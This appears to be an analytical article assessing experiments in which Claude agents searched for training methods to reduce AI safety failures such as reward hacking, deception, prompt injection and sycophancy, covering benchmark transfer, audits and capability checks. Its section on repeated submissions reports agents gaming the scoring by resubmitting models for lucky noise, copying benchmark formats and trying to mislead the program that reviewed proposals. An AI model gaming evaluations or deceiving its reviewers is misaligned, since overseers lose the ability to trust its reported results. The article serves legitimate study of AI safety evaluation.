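The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. Closing 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 49% on another gives 63%, but closing none of it on the second gives zero. An agent therefore had to improve every visible benchmark to score above zero.

| Failure | Headroom closed on visible benchmarks | What the held-out benchmark tests |
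|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (giving harmful help after a disguised request) | 67% | A new family of disguises and a different grader |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, in new occupations |
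| Privacy violation | 57% | Cases under a regulation left out of the search |
| Power seeking | 41% | Unseen games from one of the visible benchmarks |
| Hallucination (making unsupported claims) | 40% | Whether summaries match their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | Users who push back over several turns |

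The method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks. If training had no effect on held-out behaviour, this would happen only about once in a thousand times. The agents had therefore found improvements that extend beyond the visible benchmarks.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement carried over, because Chen and colleagues show the held-out scores as bars, without exact values to compare with the ten percentages above. Even with exact values, the differences would not be ordinary score gaps, since a benchmark with tool-using agents differs by design from one with text prompts, as some of the hidden cases in OWE-Bench differed from the provided ones.

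Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of each visible improvement is luck, because each winner was chosen from about 150 scored methods. The benchmarks averaged around 200 test examples each. If 150 unrelated methods were equally good, and the untrained score was 50% on each of four benchmarks of that size, luck would raise the winner's share of headroom closed by about 9 percentage points. The agents' methods resembled one another, which lowers this figure. Luck of that size would matter for sycophancy, where the winner closed 26% of the headroom, but hardly for deception, where it closed 82%.

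### One visible benchmark instead of several

To find out whether the variety of visible benchmarks mattered, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on prompt injection with only one visible benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on it. They then scored the same method on three benchmarks that the team had not used:

| Benchmark | Visible to this team? | Headroom closed |
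|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize the two Tensor Trust results and conclude that the method was specific to one benchmark. But nearly all of the improvement carried over to InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection in the main experiment. Anyone who had used InjecAgent as the only hidden test would have concluded that one visible benchmark was enough. A single held-out benchmark can therefore be as misleading as a single visible one.

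A larger test on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Each of three teams of eight agents had a different visible benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the headroom on the three benchmarks. Chen and colleagues scored each team's winning method on three measures that had not been used to select it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change from the untrained model was within 0.03 of zero for all three teams.

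This average needs careful interpretation because one of its three parts is the share of harmless requests that the model answers. A model that refuses more of everything would score worse on that part and better on the other two. But two of the three measures fell and one rose, so the score on at least one unseen jailbreak benchmark must have got worse. In the main experiment, where the agents had several visible benchmarks, the top method improved the score on the held-out jailbreak benchmark.

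The evidence favours using several visible benchmarks, but it doesn't show how many are needed. Chen and colleagues compared one benchmark with three to five, but did not try two or vary the number while keeping everything else the same. The contents of the benchmarks may matter more than their number, because three benchmarks that reward the same shortcut would offer little more protection than one.

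### Audits of better and worse methods

Chen and colleagues also tested the trained models with Petri, an auditing tool. In Petri, one language model invents a situation and converses with the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The scenarios were new, and nobody had used Petri scores to choose a method in the main experiment. Models trained with the agents' methods were safer than untrained ones for almost every type of failure and conversation length.

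For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from different places in the visible ranking:

| Method | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The visible score was a good guide up to the middle of the ranking, but choosing the top-ranked method over a mid-ranked one brought little or no further benefit. Toledo and colleagues' agents had a similar problem with their final choice.

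Overfitting to the visible benchmarks is one possible cause. Chen and colleagues suggest others: the benchmarks may not measure anything needed for further progress on the audit, or such small models may not be able to get much safer with 30 minutes of training. Progress could also have continued too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure.

Two further runs, in which Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that a language model judged novel, also suggest that the visible score and the audit can give different results. For sycophancy, the best novel method closed more of the visible headroom than the ordinary one (34% against 23%) but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, both methods closed 41% of the visible headroom, but the novel one was far safer in the audit. Each failure had only one novel run, so chance could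 have contributed to either result.

### Larger and newer models

Chen and colleagues tested transfer to new models by applying a winning method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For four of the ten failures, the larger model also came from a different developer. The improvements on the held-out benchmarks persisted, and the audit scores were at least as good as those of the untrained larger models.

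Chen and colleagues chose which method to audit and try on a larger model by taking the leading methods on the visible benchmarks and picking the one with the highest held-out score. They acknowledge that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice. This should inflate the chosen method's held-out score only slightly, because picking the highest scorer among three equally good methods on 200 examples raises the expected score by at most about 3 percentage points.

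These results look better than those from the trial on Claude Sonnet 4, but they come from models with at most 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues also ran a different kind of test with a production-grade model, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

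In that experiment, however, Sonnet 5 made more than 50 attempts to improve the audit score itself. The 65% is therefore a validation score with no corresponding hidden-test score. The result shows that an agent could find useful training data for a frontier model, but not that a method discovered on a small model would work on a large one.

### Capability checks and refusals

A model can score higher on a safety benchmark by becoming less useful. Chen and colleagues therefore tested every method on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions. They rejected a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

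This rule only catches large losses because, with so few questions, a method could fail only if its score dropped by more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods scored lower at following instructions for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop could be chance by itself, but ten drops out of ten suggest a real loss, even though some of the failures share an untrained model. Mathematics scores fell by 10 points in the reward hacking run and by 5 in the social bias run. Anthropic also acknowledges that the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured.

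In two runs of a week each, agents tried to improve ten safety dimensions together on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Submissions were again scored with a Petri audit, with an added check that the model did not refuse more harmless requests than before. On the 32-billion model, the submission with the highest combined score, 48.0, failed this check. The best one that passed scored 21.6 and was exactly at the check's limit. The winner for the 72-billion model passed the check by 0.001 on a scale from 1 to 10.

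Where safety and usefulness conflict, a search that keeps the highest-scoring method that passes a safety check will tend to select one that barely passes. Some selected methods will also have passed by luck, which retesting on new questions could detect.

### Repeated submissions

Chen and colleagues searched the agents' logs for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping that noise in the scoring would raise the result. In ten, an agent imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals (in some, it did both).

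None of the 39 attempts won, and only one reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The low rate is reassuring but not conclusive, because the searchers were also Claude models and the count leaves out any attempts they missed. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the headroom and the agents' best method closed 67%. On sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%.

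The comparison uses the visible benchmarks, on which the agents had tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. The researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, so selection had little effect on their scores, while the agents' scores reflect both luck and real improvement from feedback. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Scoring the human ideas on the held-out benchmarks and in the audits would have removed most of the advantage the agents got from luck, but not the advantage they got from learning from failed attempts, which could easily be larger.

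Starting from a human idea didn't noticeably raise the agents' visible scores. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began with one of the researchers' ideas and 30 that began without one, and both groups reached similar scores.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic ran both experiments and sells the models that did the research, so it has an interest in showing that they can do it well. Wen and Kirchner worked on both experiments, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Claude models also reviewed the agents' proposals, looked for cheating, and conducted and judged the audits. If these reviewing models share a blind spot with the agents, all of these checks could miss the same problem.

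Anthropic has published results that count against its own headline figures, including the failed trial on Sonnet 4 and the single-benchmark tests. The Decoder gave the failed trial more prominence than Anthropic did, but its article relies on Anthropic's numbers rather than a new test.

Both teams have released their code, so outsiders could make the missing measurements. For the April experiment, they could randomly split the chat test examples in half, let the server score only one half during the search, and score the winning student on the other half at the end. The difference in its accuracy between the two halves would be an ordinary score gap.
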